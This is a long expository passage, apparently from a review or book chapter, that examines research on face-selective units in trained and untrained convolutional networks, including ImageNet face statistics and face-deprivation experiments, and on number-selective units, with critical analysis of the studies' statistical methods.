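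This evidence comes from observation, without a count of misses or false alarms, and such evidence can mislead. Another channel, channel 2, responded to both dog faces and flowers printed on a blanket, but it looked like a dog-face detector because the nine pictures that activated it most strongly all showed dogs.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) gathered such judgements more systematically. They compared two AlexNet networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs labelled only with one of 205 types of scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". For each channel, paid workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most, named what they had in common and marked the exceptions. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 141 of 256 channels detected objects, although no label named an object. Fifteen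 responded to buildings, six to lamps and nine to people. Each of those nine responded to people at a particular scale or doing a particular thing. In the ImageNet network, 15 channels responded to dogs, which make up many of ImageNet's categories.

The workers saw only the strongest responses, so these counts, like precision, don't reflect the objects a channel misses. A "lamp" channel may miss most lamps. The pattern across objects is more informative. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of channels for each object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a separate set of annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most useful clue. Frequency and usefulness overlap, and this is one network, but the comparison suggests that training produces detectors for the things that help with the task.

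The team also measured how much of a picture a channel depends on. They covered small patches at about 5,000 positions in each image and recorded where the response changed. In the ImageNet network's last pooling layer, the region that affected the response was about 70 pixels wide, although the design allows 195. A channel at this depth can therefore respond to a whole face if the face spans about a third of the picture, but in a close-up it probably responds to only part of the face.

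### The faces in ImageNet

ImageNet's 1,000 categories include three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Many photographs in other categories also contain people. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, ran a commercial face detector on all 1,431,093 pictures and paid workers to correct the results. They counted 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, 17% of the total.

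Faces are unevenly spread across ImageNet's categories. They appear in 97.5% of the bridegroom pictures and in 0.1% of those of the rock beauty, a tropical fish. In 106 categories, more than half of the pictures contain a face. The share of pictures with a face is 59% for clothing, 48% for musical instruments and 35% for wheeled vehicles, but under 2% for birds and for insects. A network trained on ImageNet has therefore processed a couple of hundred thousand photographs with faces in them, even though none of its labels are for faces.

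The count also affects the results of Le and colleagues' test, which used random ImageNet photographs as non-faces. If 17% of those photographs also contained a face, about 4,000 were mislabelled, and some of the best unit's detections that were scored as errors were correct.

### Why detecting a face helps to name other things

Yosinski and colleagues suggested that networks learn to detect faces because faces are "useful partial information" for the final decision. For example, a clothing picture is about 35 times as likely as a bird picture to contain a face, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, finding a face would raise the odds of clothing over bird to about 35 to 1.

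Training can turn that statistical advantage into a detector. Suppose that a channel's response *r* feeds directly into the output, with a weight *v<sub>c</sub>* for each category *c*. (AlexNet has two layers in between, which complicates the sum but not the reasoning.) With the usual measure of error *L*, the effect of a small increase in *r* is

∂*L*/∂*r* = Σ*<sub>c</sub>* *p<sub>c</sub>v<sub>c</sub>* − *v*<sub>correct</sub>

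where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that the network assigns to category *c*. A stronger response reduces the error when the channel's weight for the correct category is higher than its average weight for the categories in contention. If a channel happens to respond slightly more to faces, its weights for harmonicas and sunglasses will tend to grow and its weights for birds to shrink. From then on, pictures of harmonicas push the channel's response up and pictures of birds push it down. Harmonicas and sunglasses look quite different, but their pictures often share a face, so the channel's filter shifts towards faces.

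Yang and colleagues trained 15 networks on ImageNet with every face blurred and tested them on blurred pictures too. The share of pictures for which the correct label was among a network's five best guesses fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average, but by 8.7 points for masks and 8.9 for harmonicas. People hold or wear these objects against the face, so blurring also damages the picture of the object, and the loss does not measure the value of face detection alone. For most categories, other clues evidently made up for the missing faces. One may be a blurred oval above a pair of shoulders, which still shows that a person is present.

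After further training on 5,000 portraits, networks trained on the altered pictures recognised attributes such as smiling and eyeglasses about as well as networks trained on the originals, though AlexNet did a few points worse. Features learned with few clear faces can evidently be a good starting point for learning about faces.

### Self-supervised networks and transformers

Many newer vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers, and repeatedly update each list using information from the others. Some learn without labels, for example by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. One such model, DINOv3, learned from about 1.7 billion images.

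Al-Zyoud and El Saddik (*Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models*, 2026) tested whether DINOv3 represents the parts of a face consistently across people. In 200 pairs of faces, they matched each patch of one face to the patch of the other picture that DINOv3 represented most similarly. 83.0% of matches fell in the same part of the face, such as the nose or the hair, against 23.0% for random matching. Random matching is an easy baseline to beat because they cropped every picture around the face, so position alone would pair many noses with noses. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, is a more informative comparison. It scored 67.8% on similarly cropped pictures, and on the eyes, brows, nose and mouth alone it scored 43.3%, against 68.6% for DINOv3.

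So a model trained without labels can learn detailed information about faces, in this case more than a model trained on captions. The result does not show that DINOv3 has face-selective units, because the similarity measure compares whole lists of 1,024 numbers and would give the same value if the information were spread evenly across them.

A model's answers are even less direct evidence. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) asked six vision models to classify parts of objects that look like faces, such as electrical outlets, and compared the answers with those for shuffled versions. LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures, chose "human" for 59% of the face-like regions and 25% of the shuffled ones, as expected of a face-selective response. Qwen2-VL, a model of the same type, chose "human" for 51% of the face-like regions, 59% of the shuffled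 ones and every patch of plain colour. When the question named the categories without describing them as kinds of face, LLaVA-1.5's figure for face-like regions fell to 11%, below the 17% for background from the same photographs. A transformer trained on ImageNet, tested without a written question, rarely chose "human" and did so slightly more often for shuffled regions than for intact ones.

### Training AlexNet without faces

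All these networks were trained on pictures that included faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to remove them. A face-detection program first screened ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Two people then independently looked for whole or partial faces of humans or other primates, in any orientation, and for human-like drawings, cartoons and objects. The team discarded a picture if either person found one, and dropped any category left with fewer than 640 pictures. They trained AlexNet from random starting weights on the remaining 662,619 photographs, in 736 categories, and compared it with a standard AlexNet trained on all 1,000 categories.

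To find face-selective channels, Xu and colleagues used 205 new categories, one of faces and 204 of objects. They analyzed whole channels rather than individual units, averaging each fifth-layer channel's response over all its positions and then over the pictures in each category. A channel counted as face-selective if its average response was highest for faces and differed significantly from its response to the second-highest category in a rank-sum test corrected for multiple comparisons.

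The face-deprived network had two face-selective channels and the standard network had four. The larger difference was in how selective they were. In the standard network, the response to faces was on average 3.63 times the response to the second-placed category, and in the deprived network 1.29 times. The team also calculated the sparseness of each channel's responses across the *n* object categories,

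*S* = (Σ*rᵢ* / *n*)² / (Σ*rᵢ*² / *n*)

where *rᵢ* is the channel's average response to category *i*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *S* is 1 if a channel responds equally to everything and close to 0 if it responds to very few categories. The face channels averaged 0.25 in the standard network and 0.71 in the deprived one. By this measure, the deprived network's "face" channels responded to a great many things and to faces only somewhat more.

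Five more deprived networks, each with new starting weights, had one or two face-selective channels each, and these channels also preferred faces to tools in a set of pictures made for brain-scanning studies. The preference therefore did not depend on one training run or one set of photographs. But this does not show that the networks favor faces over other categories. If the layer's 256 channels were divided evenly among the 205 categories by their strongest response, each category would get 1.25 channels, which is about the number found for faces.

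The deprived network still did well on face tasks after Xu and colleagues replaced its upper layers with a new classifier trained on 70 pictures from each of the 205 categories. It recognised 86.5% of the remaining faces as faces, against 93.9% for the standard network, so its error rate was more than double. Xu and colleagues describe face categorisation as not significantly impaired, but the test used 930 faces, and a gap of seven points is too large to put down to the choice of pictures.

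The deprived network was slightly better than the standard network at telling 133 people apart, with 69.3% correct against 65.9%. The new classifier had again learned from faces, 250 of each person. The result therefore shows that features developed for objects carry enough information to distinguish faces, but not that a network can recognise faces with no experience of them. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, the deprived version was also a little worse at detecting faces and a little better at identifying them.

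Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how the two networks represent faces. In the standard network, responses to faces were similar to one another and distinct from responses to bowling pins, which neither network had learned as a category. In the deprived network, responses to faces varied more and overlapped more with responses to the pins. The overlap makes faces harder to distinguish from objects, while the variation makes individual faces easier to tell apart.

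The networks also differed in how they responded to inverted faces. People recognise upright faces better than inverted ones, and many psychologists take this as a sign that they process an upright face as a whole. The two most selective channels of the standard network responded more strongly to 20 upright faces than to the same faces inverted. The two most selective channels of the deprived network showed no significant difference, and a direct test confirmed that the inversion effect differed between the networks. This suggests that the deprived network's channels respond more to texture or separate features than to how the features are arranged.

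Some of these differences may have causes other than faces. The standard network was trained on nearly twice as many photographs and 264 more categories. A fairer comparison would be to remove the same number of photographs and categories that don't contain faces, and check whether face selectivity falls as much.

### What could still teach the network about faces

Xu and colleagues removed primate faces but kept the faces of other animals. ImageNet has many categories of dogs, cats and birds, and most of these pictures probably remained because they seldom include people. A dog's head has two dark eyes above a nose and a mouth, and a network that must distinguish many breeds would benefit from representing it in detail. Channel 151 in Yosinski and colleagues' network responds to humans, cats and lions. The deprived network's face-selective channels may therefore be animal-head detectors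 that also respond to people. Repeating the experiment without animal pictures would test this.

Ordinary objects can also have a face-like arrangement. Chen and colleagues ran a face detector on more than 4,500 photographs of things in which people see a face, and it detected a face in about 1% of them. An automatic screen would therefore miss nearly all such pictures. Human screeners would catch a cartoon or a doll but might miss the front of a car.

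Missed human faces are a less likely explanation. If one picture in 1,000 still contained a face, about 660 such pictures would remain, spread too thinly across the categories to help much with classification. The screening also seems to have removed more pictures than necessary. The 264 dropped categories account for roughly 340,000 of the lost photographs, so the team took about 280,000 more from the categories it kept. That is about 30% of the pictures in those categories, well above the 17% with faces that Yang and colleagues found in ImageNet as a whole.

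Experiments on animals have used a stricter form of deprivation. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques whose carers wore masks for the animals' first year, while room dividers hid the other monkeys. Brain scans then showed no face regions, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed normally. Xu and colleagues report that the same experiment found weak and variable responses to faces in the usual area. They also cite an earlier experiment in which monkeys raised without seeing faces could still tell them apart. Their network similarly combined a weak preference for faces with a usable ability to distinguish them. But a brain scan averages over many neurons, so a missing region does not rule out scattered face cells, and two channels out of 256 would hardly show up as a region.

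Some of the network's preference for faces may also exist before training. When Baek and colleagues trained a network on 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces, its face-selective units became less selective than they had been with random weights.

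## Face units in networks with random weights

Part of the weak preference for faces in a network trained without them may come from its starting weights. Baek and colleagues applied their face test, which compares faces with hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, to untrained AlexNets with 100 separately drawn sets of random weights. On average, 250 units in the last convolutional layer, about 0.58% of the layer, met the criterion for face selectivity, with a standard deviation of 63 between networks.

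The same group had reported the finding a year earlier, using different comparison pictures, in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020). They compared faces with 15 other categories in an AlexNet whose weights they had randomly permuted, so the finding does not depend on the particular comparison set of hands, horns and chairs.

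### Where the units appear

Face-selective units are almost absent from the first two layers. The table gives their share of each layer and the width of the image region that one unit covers, which is calculated from AlexNet's filter sizes and step lengths.

| Convolutional layer | Face-selective units | Width of region covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 11 pixels |
| 2 | 0.047% | 51 pixels |
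| 3 | 0.491% | 99 pixels |
| 4 | 0.534% | 131 pixels |
| 5 | 0.579% | 163 pixels |

Baek and colleagues conclude that face selectivity needs several rounds of filtering and rectification. The widths suggest a simpler explanation, that units in early layers see too little of the picture. A unit in the second layer covers less than a quarter of the picture's width, so it will often take in an eye or a cheek but not the arrangement of the face. Each extra layer adds both another round of processing and a wider view, so this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Testing a random network with one layer of very large filters could separate them.

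The face units do not seem to come from just a few filters, because their number did not differ significantly between filters. Units that share a filter also differed in selectivity across positions. A unit's face selectivity therefore depends partly on the position of its filter relative to the faces in the test pictures, although the units kept their preference when the team moved, resized or rotated the faces within a fairly wide range.

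Baek and colleagues also varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value, and the number of face units and their face-selectivity index (FSI) hardly changed. This check is limited because, in a network of weighted sums, rectification and pooling, multiplying every weight in a layer by the same constant multiplies every response by that constant, leaving the order of the responses and the FSI unchanged. The network also had random biases, and without them the result would be guaranteed. Drawing the weights from a flat distribution instead of a bell curve also made little difference, as expected when each response adds up hundreds or thousands of random terms.

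### Scrambled faces, textures and new faces

Units might prefer faces because they respond to skin texture or to a single eye. To test this, the team used scrambled faces, which have all the parts but in the wrong places, and "texform" faces, which keep the local texture statistics but lose the overall shape.

The face units' average response was higher to an intact face than to a scrambled one in about 94% of pairs (calculated from the reported *p*-value). This was close to guaranteed, because units were selected only if they responded more to faces than to five other categories, including scrambled faces. The texforms are better evidence because they were not used in the selection. The average response was higher to an intact face than to a texform in about 90% of pairs. Neither scrambled faces nor texforms produced a stronger response than ordinary non-face pictures did.

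Baek and colleagues take this to mean that the units are selective for the whole face. The controls make a preference for isolated parts or skin texture unlikely. But scrambling a face or turning it into texture also destroys its coarse pattern of light and dark, so a unit that responded to a blurred oval with two dark patches would pass both tests.

The units also responded clearly more to four new sets of faces than to non-face pictures: 50 faces left over from the original set, 16 used in recordings from monkeys, 50 from a large face collection and 50 made by a computer program. But these sets contained only faces. A photograph from another collection can differ from the original chairs and hands in background, contrast and framing as well as content, so new photographs of chairs might have raised the response too.

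### The sample of 465 units

Most of the follow-up tests used a sample of 465 face units. The methods section does not identify the network or networks they came from, and the article describes 465 only as the total number of face units "in untrained networks". The team compares a decoder that uses these units with one that uses 43,264 units, exactly the number in one network's last layer. If the 465 units do come from one network, that network had unusually many, 3.4 standard deviations above the average of 250.

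In the training experiments, the sample from ten untrained networks contained 4,267 face units, or about 427 per network. The count evidently varies between parts of the study by more than the figure of 250 ± 63 suggests. These discrepancies make the exact number unreliable, but they don't cast doubt on whether the units exist.

Baek and colleagues describe the FSI of the 465 units as comparable to that of 158 monkey neurons. A rank-sum test, which mainly detects whether one group tends to have higher values, showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.08). A second test, which is sensitive to the whole shape of the distributions, did show a difference (*p* = 0.0002), so the two groups have similar typical values but different spreads.

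### Pictures made to suit a unit

To see what a face unit responds to most, the team built preferred images in two ways. The first method was reverse correlation. They showed the network 2,500 pictures of bright and dark blurred spots at random positions, multiplied each picture by the unit's response to it, and added up the results. They repeated this procedure 100 times, each time placing new spots on top of the latest result. The second method used an image generator and a form of artificial evolution. In each of 100 generations, the program kept the five pictures that activated the unit most and recombined and mutated the rest.

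Both methods produced patterns that look roughly like faces, while units selective for flowers produced patterns that look like flowers. The reverse-correlation images are more convincing because the other method's generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, which include faces, and could have added facial detail itself.

The team measured the likeness by correlating each preferred image, pixel by pixel, with the 200 test faces. The preferred images of face units correlated more strongly with the faces than those of units selective for other things did. These correlations were only a few hundredths, but still higher than the average correlation between two test faces, which was nearly zero. An average face would also correlate more strongly with individual faces than they do with each other. If every picture is the average face plus its own independent variation, and two pictures correlate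 at ρ, then the average correlates with each picture at about √ρ. A correlation of 0.001 between faces would give about 0.03 for the average. Baek and colleagues also conclude that the units' preferred images resemble an averaged or prototype face rather than any particular one.

### Detecting faces with a decoder

Next, the team trained a decoder to tell faces from other pictures, using the untrained network's responses to 40 of the held-out face pictures and 40 held-out pictures of other things. A decoder given a single face unit did better than chance, and one given all 465 face units did about as well as one given the entire layer.

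The decoder was trained on labelled faces, although the network itself was untrained. The experiment shows that the network's random responses contain enough information about faces for a simple rule to extract. Earlier work had found the same for objects in general. Baek and colleagues cite an experiment by Jarrett and others in which a single layer of random filters worked nearly as well as a trained layer for recognizing 101 kinds of object.

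The team also trained decoders on the same number of "non-selective" units, and these did much worse. That comparison exaggerates the value of the face units, because the team had picked units with no selective response to any of the categories, and such units could hardly help to tell the categories apart. Only 7,776 units, 18% of the layer, counted as non-selective, so the group cannot include every unit that failed the face test. A random sample from the whole layer would have been a fairer comparison.

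Decoders trained only on units selective for hands, horns, flowers or chairs detected faces about as well as decoders trained on face units, so the information about faces is not confined to the face units. A low response from horn and flower units is also a clue that the picture shows a face.

### Why random filters favour some categories

Random filters are not blind to the structure of images. Take a filter *w* whose weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and apply it to two image patches *x* and *y*. The expected squared difference between the two responses is

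E[(*w*·*x* − *w*·*y*)²] = σ²‖*x* − *y*‖²

so patches that are close together tend to get similar responses, and patches that are far apart tend to get different ones. With many filters the chance variation averages out, and the layer's responses roughly keep the distances between the patches. Pictures that form a cluster going in will still form one coming out. Rectification and pooling distort the distances, and pooling may even help, because it makes slightly shifted copies of the same shape more alike.

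Some categories should therefore yield more selective units than others. Chance alone determines whether a unit responds more, on average, to faces or to chairs. When a category's pictures are similar to one another and unlike everything else, the difference in average response is typically large compared with the spread of responses within the category.

A category that is twice as distinctive can have about 200 times as many selective units. If responses follow bell curves, a unit that barely passes a comparison in the face test has a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. If the gaps also follow a bell curve across units, centered on zero, about one unit in 6,000 passes when the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.1, and about one in 27 passes when it is 0.2.

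Baek and colleagues tested the idea with the silhouette index, a standard measure of clustering. For picture *i* it is

*SIᵢ* = (*bᵢ* − *aᵢ*) / max(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*)

where *a* is the distance within the category (the average distance of its pictures from their centre) and *b* is the distance between categories (the average distance between their centres). The index is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and falls below 0 when the pictures of a category are more spread out than the categories are far apart. The team calculated it from the responses of the last convolutional layer to ImageNet's categories and to an added set of faces. Among the categories with selective units, it correlated at 0.585 with the number of those units.

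The correlation is moderate and accounts for about a third of the variation between categories. The clusters were also faint. The team found no selective units for any category with an index below 0.036, the value at which the spread within a category is 96.4% of the distance between categories. They suggest that this may be a threshold for selectivity, but the steep rise in the calculation above would look much the same without a true threshold.

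The test is also partly circular. The team calculated the index from the responses of the same layer in which it counted selective units, and if many units respond distinctively to a category, that will make the category form a cluster there. A better test of the explanation would be to predict the number of selective units from the pictures alone.

### Faces among other categories

If clustering explains the face units, it should also produce units selective for other categories, and the counts are consistent with this. The sample that contained 465 face units also contained 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and only 7 for hands, though hands matter a good deal to primates.

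The team found selective units for 39 ImageNet categories. The category with the most was "web site", which consists of screenshots. Others included jack-o'-lanterns, shavers, ice makers and gazanias, which are daisy-like flowers. Faces, added from a separate collection, ranked 17th. The gazania units also passed the controls that the face units had passed, responding much less to scrambled gazanias and gazania textures than to whole flowers, so those controls don't set the face units apart.

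Preferred images tended to be simple for categories with many selective units and more complicated for categories with few, such as some orchids and slot machines. Baek and colleagues conclude that a simple, distinctive layout is enough to produce face selectivity, which may not be a special kind of tuning.

A ranking of 17th out of roughly a thousand is still high, but it doesn't show that faces are a natural category for vision, because web sites and shavers also rank high and are not natural categories for any animal. The ranking also depends on the pictures. Photographs in a face collection are usually cropped around the face, which makes them more alike than ImageNet's pictures of dogs in gardens, for example. The same faces in varied scenes would probably rank lower.

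### Toilets, sofas and changes of viewpoint

The same laboratory repeated the work with furniture and other household objects. Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, rendered pictures from three-dimensional models in nine categories and showed them to 20 AlexNets with random weights. On average they found 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. The other six categories, which included beds, chairs and tables, averaged 32 units.

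The number of units again correlated with the silhouette index (correlation 0.62). The reported *p*-value, below 10⁻²⁰, seems to treat each category in each network as a separate data point. With only the nine categories as data points, the same correlation would have a *p*-value of about 0.07, so this second test of the clustering explanation is suggestive at best.

The study was mainly about viewpoint. Cheon and colleagues turned the objects from 90° left to 90° right and found that toilet units kept their preference over an average range of about 105°. The pictures resembled the front view over a narrower range, so pixel similarity alone does not explain the tolerance. Some units responded to only one viewpoint, while about 96 of the toilet units in the last layer responded similarly to all five viewpoints tested.

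To explain these tolerant units, the team looked at their inputs from the layer below. A unit that preferred one viewpoint had larger weights, on average, from lower units that preferred the same viewpoint, whereas a tolerant unit had roughly equal weights from lower units that preferred different viewpoints. Adding up those lower units' preferred images in nearly equal parts could therefore reproduce the tolerant unit's preferred image. These balanced weights arose by chance among tens of thousands of random combinations, and the test picked out the units that had them.

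When the team trained a decoder on front views and tested it on turned objects, it did as well with tolerant units as when it was trained on all viewpoints, but worse with the other units. However, the label "invariant" again rests on a non-significant result, this time from an ANOVA with 50 pictures per viewpoint. Baek and colleagues had defined invariance for faces in a similar way, using only 10 people at each of five angles, so their test could easily have missed a real difference.

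### What training does to the units

Training can make face units more or less selective for faces, or remove them. Baek and colleagues trained three versions of AlexNet: one on 500 ImageNet categories without faces, one on the usual 1,000 categories, and one on the usual 1,000 plus a category of faces. They then looked for face units in each network as before.

| Network | Face units in ten networks | FSI compared with untrained |
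|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4,267 | – |
| Trained without faces | 2,452 | lower |
| Trained on standard ImageNet | 3,561 | lower |
| Trained on ImageNet plus faces | 3,585 | higher |

All three kinds of training reduced the number of face units. Baek and colleagues suggest that training on faces prunes the weakly tuned units and sharpens the strongly tuned ones. A decoder using the face units did better after training with the added faces than before any training, and worse after training without faces.

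The lower FSI after standard training is surprising because Xu and colleagues found strongly face-selective channels in a standard AlexNet. The choice of index may partly explain the difference. A large spread of responses lowers a unit's FSI, as would happen if a trained unit responded very strongly to some faces and not at all to others. Xu and colleagues used a ratio of average responses, which does not include the spread.

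The training setup limits what we can conclude from the rise in FSI after adding faces. The faces had their own labelled category, so this network was explicitly trained to recognise them, and the pictures came from those used elsewhere in the study. The network trained without faces also had half as many categories to learn, which could have changed its units in ways unrelated to faces.

These results are evidence against the idea that the face-selective units in random networks are an early form of the detectors found in trained networks. If they were, one would expect ordinary training, which includes many faces, to strengthen them. The experiment compared populations of units before and after training, with no report of whether the same units stayed face-selective. Following individual units through training would show whether those that initially prefer faces are more likely to become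 face detectors.

### An average-face template

Much of the evidence is consistent with each unit being a rough template for the average face in the test pictures. In a frontal photograph, the eyes are two dark patches in the upper half of a lighter oval, with a lighter nose between them and a darker mouth below. A unit that gives positive weight to the light regions and negative weight to the dark ones will respond to most such photographs, whether or not it is specialized for faces.

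The selection procedure favours such units. For a simple filter *w*, the gap between its average responses to faces and to other things is

*w*·(*m*<sub>face</sub> − *m*<sub>other</sub>)

where *m*<sub>face</sub> and *m*<sub>other</sub> are the average pictures of the two groups. The gap is largest for filters whose weights happen to match the difference between the averages. Searching tens of thousands of random units for a large gap is therefore a search for the ones that best match an average face. In deeper layers the match is between patterns of responses instead of pixels, so it tolerates some shift and change of size, but the logic is the same.

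A template of this kind would account for nearly all the results. Scrambling and texforms destroy the layout it depends on, while new frontal faces share that layout and so activate the template. Reverse correlation, which adds up the patterns of light and dark that raise a unit's response, should recover something like a blurred face. Cheon and colleagues found the same for objects, where the preferred image of a viewpoint-tolerant unit resembled the average of the object's views.

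Baek and colleagues report that their units also show the inversion effect, responding less to upside-down faces, as face cells in monkeys do. But Leonard van Dyck and Walter Gruber (2022), in their review *Modeling biological face recognition with deep convolutional neural networks*, cite more recent work in which only networks trained on faces showed the effect. The disagreement may come from how researchers choose the units. Units selected for their response to upright faces should respond less to upside-down ones even without any special processing of faces, because turning a face over moves the dark patches to the other half of the oval.

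Baek and colleagues would accept some of this, since they describe the preferred images as resembling a prototype face and call the selectivity "primitive". The disagreement is over whether such units count as face-selective, which depends on the definition. A template qualifies if the unit only has to respond more to faces than to the available alternatives. A stricter definition would also require the unit to reject a non-face with the same light and dark regions, and nobody has shown that these units do. The tests did not include such non-faces, nor photographic negatives, which keep the outline of every feature but swap light and dark.

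Even a crude template can be useful. In Le and colleagues' experiment, a fixed picture used as a template detected faces better than the best unit in their random network.

### Do the units survive new pictures?

In an early, favourable response, Van Dyck and Gruber took the finding as evidence that elementary face selectivity comes from the statistics of layered networks and does not require experience with faces. They also noted that results on untrained networks conflict. In one comparison with monkeys, responses in both trained and untrained networks became more specific to individual people and less dependent on viewpoint towards the later layers. In a comparison with human patients, this happened only in trained networks.

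Two studies from 2026 challenge the finding itself. Both selected units with one set of pictures and tested them with other sets of new faces and new non-faces, which Baek and colleagues had not done.

Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, searched a ResNet-50, a deeper network than AlexNet, for units that responded more to faces than to either objects or scenes. They found candidate units when the network had random weights, but these units did not prefer faces in two further sets of pictures. In eight networks of the same design trained without labels, the face units in the final layer still preferred faces in both sets.

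This shows that a unit's preference in one set of pictures may not hold in another. It is weaker evidence about Baek and colleagues' units, because Janini and Cichy did not closely match the pictures they used to select units. They placed the faces, at varying sizes, on a plain grey background, whereas the scenes filled the frame. In a random network, many candidate units may have responded to the grey border rather than to the faces. This is less likely with Baek and colleagues' pictures, which were matched and all had similar backgrounds.

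Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity in artificial networks*, followed the original experiment more closely. They selected units using pictures from the same source as Baek and colleagues' and tested four network designs, including AlexNet, each with five draws of random weights. A face unit had to respond more to faces than to bodies, scenes, objects, written characters and scrambled pictures, with a *t*-value above 7 in each comparison. None of the 20 untrained networks had units that met this criterion for all three of faces, bodies and scenes, and several had no selective units at all.

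A *t*-value of 7 requires only a modestly stronger preference than Baek and colleagues' criterion of 0.001, even though it corresponds to a *p*-value of about 10⁻¹¹. With 288 pictures per category and bell-shaped responses, a unit passes if it responds more strongly to a face than to a picture from the other category in about 66% of pairs, compared with about 60% in the original study. So few random units meet the stricter criterion that most of them probably have only a slight preference.

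Dipani and Ratan Murty then lowered the threshold to 3, which a unit can meet by responding more strongly to the face in only about 57% of face and non-face pairs, and found selective units in the untrained networks. These units did not consistently prefer faces on 320 new pictures of faces, scenes, bodies and objects. Because this threshold is looser than the original one, it will have included units with a weaker preference for faces than those Baek and colleagues studied. The non-face pictures also differed, with bodies and scenes in place of flowers and horns. Nobody has yet tested units selected exactly as in the original study on new faces and new non-faces together. In the trained networks, units selected at the strict threshold still preferred faces on new pictures in every design that Dipani and Ratan Murty tried.

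## Number units in networks trained to recognise objects

Training on ImageNet's labels does not directly reward a network for telling different numbers of objects apart. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, reported that such a network nevertheless contains thousands of number-selective units. A year later, Zhang and Wu repeated the experiment with the same network design and kinds of dot pictures but more test images, and found none. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to test whether a unit is number-selective.

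### The network and its number units

The network has eight convolutional layers and five pooling layers. Each unit in its final layer receives input from the whole picture, so it could in principle respond to dots anywhere in it. After ten passes through ImageNet, the network correctly labelled 49.9% of 50,000 new photographs, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Nasr and colleagues also built in a form of lateral inhibition, the process by which active neurons suppress their neighbours. The network divides each response by

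(2 + 0.0001 Σ *aⱼ*²)<sup>0.75</sup>

where the *aⱼ* are the responses of 15 neighbouring channels at the same position. Another step keeps typical responses at a size of about 1, so the sum adds only about 0.001 to the 2. Inhibition this weak is unlikely to have produced the tuning.

The team removed the classifying layers, showed the network 336 dot images from the three stimulus sets and applied the ANOVA test. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. The table sorts them by preferred numerosity, and its last column gives the number of false positives expected if no unit responded to number or stimulus set. In that case, about 370 units would pass by chance, with their preferred numerosities spread evenly over the 16 values.

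| Preferred numerosity | Units found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,110 | 23 |
| 2 | 826 | 23 |
| 4 | 494 | 23 |
| 6 | 374 | 23 |
| 8 or 10 | 289 | 46 |
| 12, 14 or 16 | 162 | 69 |
| 18, 20, 22 or 24 | 89 | 92 |
| 26 or 28 | 124 | 46 |
| 30 | 133 | 23 |

Nasr and colleagues point out that the units' preferred numerosities cover the whole range, with more units preferring small numbers than large ones, as in monkeys. But the network has no more units preferring 18 to 24 items than chance could produce. This comparison is rough because few units are likely to be completely unaffected by the pictures. Still, the evidence for units tuned to about 20 items is much weaker than for units tuned to a few.

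The 1,110 units that prefer one item are hard to classify because the experiment had no empty pictures. Their responses may peak at one item, or they may just decrease as dots are added. Nasr and colleagues classed only 0.5% of the layer, about 190 units, as summation units, although 1,243 units preferred either 1 or 30. Their definition requires a straight-line response, so it misses units whose responses rise or fall continuously but along a strongly curved line. Many of the other units that preferred 1 or 30 could therefore be summation units too.

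When the team silenced the summation units, the tuned units changed little, and the team concluded that a network does not need summation units to develop number detectors. However, a unit counted as a summation unit only if it passed the full number test. The team did not silence units whose response rose with every added dot but also depended on dot size, so the experiment silenced only some of the units that could have done the summing.

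### How sorting units by their peaks shapes a curve

To draw tuning curves, Nasr and colleagues grouped the units by preferred numerosity, averaged the responses within each group, and rescaled each average to run from 0 to 1. This procedure can produce curves that look tuned even when the units are not.

If a unit's average responses to the 16 numerosities are pure noise with standard deviation *s*, the highest of them will lie, on average, 1.77*s* above the unit's overall mean. Averaging all the units whose highest response fell at 20 therefore gives a curve that is 1.77*s* above the mean at 20 and about 0.12*s* below it everywhere else. Rescaling turns this into a sharp peak of height 1 on a flat baseline of 0. It also hides how strong the preference is, since a unit that responds 1% more to 20 dots than to other numbers can produce the same curve as a unit that responds twice as much.

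Nasr and colleagues' curves don't look like this, because they fall away gradually on both sides of the peak. Noise alone would not do that, but similarity between pictures could. A picture of 20 dots looks much like a picture of 22, so most units will respond similarly to both, whatever feature they respond to. If *r*(*p*) is how far a unit's response to *p* items lies above its average, its expected response to *i* items, on the same scale, is roughly

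*r*(*i*) ≈ ρ(*i*, *p*) × *r*(*p*)

where ρ(*i*, *p*) is the correlation, across units, between responses to *i* items and responses to *p* items. (The formula assumes bell-shaped variation across units and ignores the extra condition that *p* is the highest point.) The averaged curve therefore partly traces how similar the network's responses are to different numbers of dots. Pictures of 20 and 22 dots are more alike than pictures of 2 and 4, so the curves should also be wider at larger numbers, as they are in monkeys.

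Researchers can remove peaks caused by noise by choosing each unit's preferred numerosity from half of the images and drawing its curve from the other half. The effect of similarity between pictures would remain, because it is a real property of the responses. Separate curves for the three stimulus sets also help. Nasr and colleagues show a few individual units whose curves have similar shapes in all three sets, but these examples can't show how common such units are.

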